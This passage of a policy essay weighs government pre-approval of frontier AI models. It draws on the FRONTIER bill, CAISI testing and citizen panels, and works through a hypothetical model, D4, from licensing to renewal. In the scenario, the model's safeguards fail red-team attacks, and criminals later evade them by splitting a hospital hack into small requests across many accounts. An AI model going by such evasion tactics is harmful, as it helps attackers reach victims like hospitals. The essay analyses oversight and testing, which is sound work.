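Delay matters more for AI than for most products because developers replace their models within months. Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. American companies would face these delays while foreign ones kept working, and anyone could download a foreign model with open weights. If the US government refused to approve a model, law-abiding customers would lose a product, but criminals could still get the capability from a foreign model.

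Finally, Castro argues that AI did not create insecure software and attackers have long exploited unpatched systems without it. The better remedy is to fix those systems and give CAISI more money for voluntary testing, which the main developers already accept. If Castro is right that similar capabilities will be available anyway, approval is sure to have drawbacks but will bring little benefit.

Castro's fear about politics proved justified within weeks, when the government's directive took Fable 5 off the market even though there was no pre-approval law. Sexton argues that the White House already has a standing veto over models, and LawAI, a legal research group, treats the directive as evidence that Congress needs to pass a law. A law could narrow the government's discretion. The July version of FRONTIER would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict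 a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework would hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a quick route to court.

These protections are incomplete, as Sexton partly concedes, because an agency in the executive branch would still be open to White House pressure. A hostile administration might prefer a clear licensing power to an export rule of doubtful legality. Publishing the pass mark and each model's score would help, since everyone could then see whether officials had blocked a model that passed.

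The comparison with aircraft probably exaggerates the delay. The two interventions of June 2026 each ended in less than three weeks, so officials can work quickly when a case has their full attention. Routine reviews would take longer, and Sexton acknowledges that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years. A deadline of a few weeks is realistic only with a budget closer to $100 million.

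Foreign competition is the most difficult objection to answer. Sexton's rule would cover every company that releases a frontier model in the United States, so foreign developers would get no advantage in that market. But it couldn't prevent sales abroad or downloads. If foreign models are six months behind, refusing to approve an American one keeps the capability from most attackers for about six months. That delay can be worthwhile if software makers use it to fix the flaws the model can find. Because repairs take time, approval works well alongside better cybersecurity, which Castro offers as an alternative to it.

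Castro's plan would also let a developer that disagreed with CAISI about a danger release the model anyway, or walk away from testing altogether.

Another worry is that rules favour the largest companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the July version of FRONTIER, replies that the bill spares smaller developers by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed a verifier. Khan warns that a review requirement can still be a tollbooth for a startup entering the frontier. The wait may hurt a startup more than the fee, since a large company can sell its older products during a review and a startup may have nothing else to sell. Raising the threshold would protect more startups but exempt more models, and Anthropic expects that the computing needed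 to train a dangerous model may fall.

### Three ways to add public consent

Congress or the voters could decide on each model separately. This would give the public the most direct control, and a refusal would have more democratic authority than one from an agency. But at the current pace of releases, Congress would have to vote every 11 to 14 days, often on evidence that most members couldn't see or assess. Members could also use each vote to reward a friendly company or punish a critic. A separate vote makes more sense for rare, irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

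Alternatively, a legislature or citizen panel could set the conditions, and an expert agency could apply them to each model. This gives citizen panels the work they do best and gives courts a written standard for reviewing the agency's decisions. The agency could also work much faster than a legislature. A panel's proposals would have force only if lawmakers promised to vote on them. Without that promise, the panel's report could go unread, like the Austrian one.

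The public would lose control over how the agency applies its conditions. If Congress asked only for "reasonable safety", the agency would in effect decide what the public had consented to. Khan similarly argues that whoever designs a benchmark determines what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would design its tests with the developers' help. A very precise standard avoids this problem but may be out of date within a year.

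A panel might also want conditions that the companies would rather leave out. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety covers catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. San Diego's council removed its license plate readers over harms far short of catastrophe. The public could not make that kind of decision about AI under a rule that allows refusal only for an imminent catastrophe.

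The third method is a permit that expires unless the public or its representatives renew it. This reverses San Diego's default for approved cameras, because the model would have to come off the market if politicians did nothing. Voters and legislators would also have a year of experience to judge by.

Renewal can become a formality, though, as it did with the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops, and a popular AI model would have millions of users asking for an extension. A yearly permit for a single model would also be of little use because the developer would probably replace the model before the year ended, so the permit would have to cover a class of models.

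### One model under a combined system

Suppose Congress combines public conditions with expiring permission. It convenes 500 randomly chosen citizens, about as many as South Korea's reactor panel had, and promises to vote on what they propose. After two months of study, they recommend these rules for models that the developer hosts itself and that score above a set level in hacking or biology:

- CAISI starts testing when the developer's staff start using the model, and has 45 days to finish, with one 30-day extension.
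- If CAISI still isn't finished, the model stays off the market, but the developer can ask a court to order a decision.
- The safeguards must block at least 99% of a secret set of attacks. The pass mark and the score are public.
- For the first 60 days, only vetted customers may use the strongest hacking functions.
- The developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours and publishes a count of misuse by type every three months.
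- Permission for the whole class expires each 1 March unless Congress renews it.

Congress passes the rules. It also makes CAISI responsible for checking compliance, a job that San Francisco's surveillance law gave to nobody.

The next spring, on 1 March, staff at a company called Dunmore begin using a new model, D4, which the company hopes to launch on 1 April. CAISI runs 2,000 attacks, and 130 get past the safeguards. The limit is 20, so on 8 April CAISI refuses permission and publishes the score but not the attacks themselves.

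The refusal leaves D4 in use inside the company, but CAISI already knows about the model and can keep an evaluator on site. The SAFE AI Act takes a similar approach, and OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors look at internal deployments periodically. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their own successors. None of this helps if a company hides a model, so the rules would also need heavy penalties and protection for employees who report violations.

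Dunmore retrains its safeguards, and in a second test on 30 April only 14 of 2,000 attacks succeed. D4 has passed, but with a sample of that size, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2%. Even at the measured 0.7%, about 700 attacks would succeed each month if people tried 100,000. CAISI therefore makes the permit conditional on Dunmore suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the safeguards. It issues the permit on 4 May, almost five weeks after the planned launch. Dunmore spent about three of those weeks fixing a real fault.

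In September, criminals use D4 to help break into a hospital's booking system. They split the attack into small, ordinary-looking requests across dozens of accounts, so no single account triggers the safeguards often enough to be suspended. Dunmore notices and tells CAISI two days later.

CAISI suspends the function that lets D4 run code on other computers, using a 45-day emergency order like the one in FRONTIER's July version. The rest of the model stays available. Dunmore could challenge the order in court but cooperates. CAISI adds divided attacks to its tests, finds that D4 blocks only 81% of them, and restores the function in October after Dunmore has improved the safeguards. CAISI's original test had missed the method, and the hospital still suffered the attack. But the permit system got the incident reported quickly and stopped others like it.

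In November a foreign company releases an open-weight model almost as capable as D4. Dunmore asks for looser rules, because criminals can now use the foreign model without safeguards.

A new citizen panel meets in January to consider renewal. By then Dunmore has replaced D4 with a newer model, which went through its own tests under the same rules. The panel has the misuse counts from all the developers in the class, which show eleven serious incidents. Seven of these involved unverified customers running code on other computers. Members also hear from hospitals and software companies that use the models to find flaws in their own systems.

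The panel accepts part of Dunmore's argument and proposes ending the 60-day restriction on hacking functions that the foreign model also offers, since the restriction now mostly delays defenders. It also proposes that developers verify the identity of anyone who uses their models to run code on other computers. In February Congress renews the class for a year with both changes, and the president signs the law. Dunmore and its competitors have until 1 March to start verifying customers or switch the function off.

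Congress votes once, on rules for every developer, so it has less opportunity to favour one company than if it voted on each model. CAISI could still show favouritism in choosing tests or vetting customers. The president could also veto the renewal, which would take the whole class off the market. And if Congress failed to agree by 1 March, millions of people would lose a service even though nobody had decided to ban it. A gentler rule would at first block only new models and new customers, and give existing customers another 90 days while Congress tried again.

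The system depends on Dunmore running D4 on its own computers. If the company had published the weights in May, CAISI could not have suspended anything in September. Models with open weights would need a stricter test before release, conducted with their safeguards removed.
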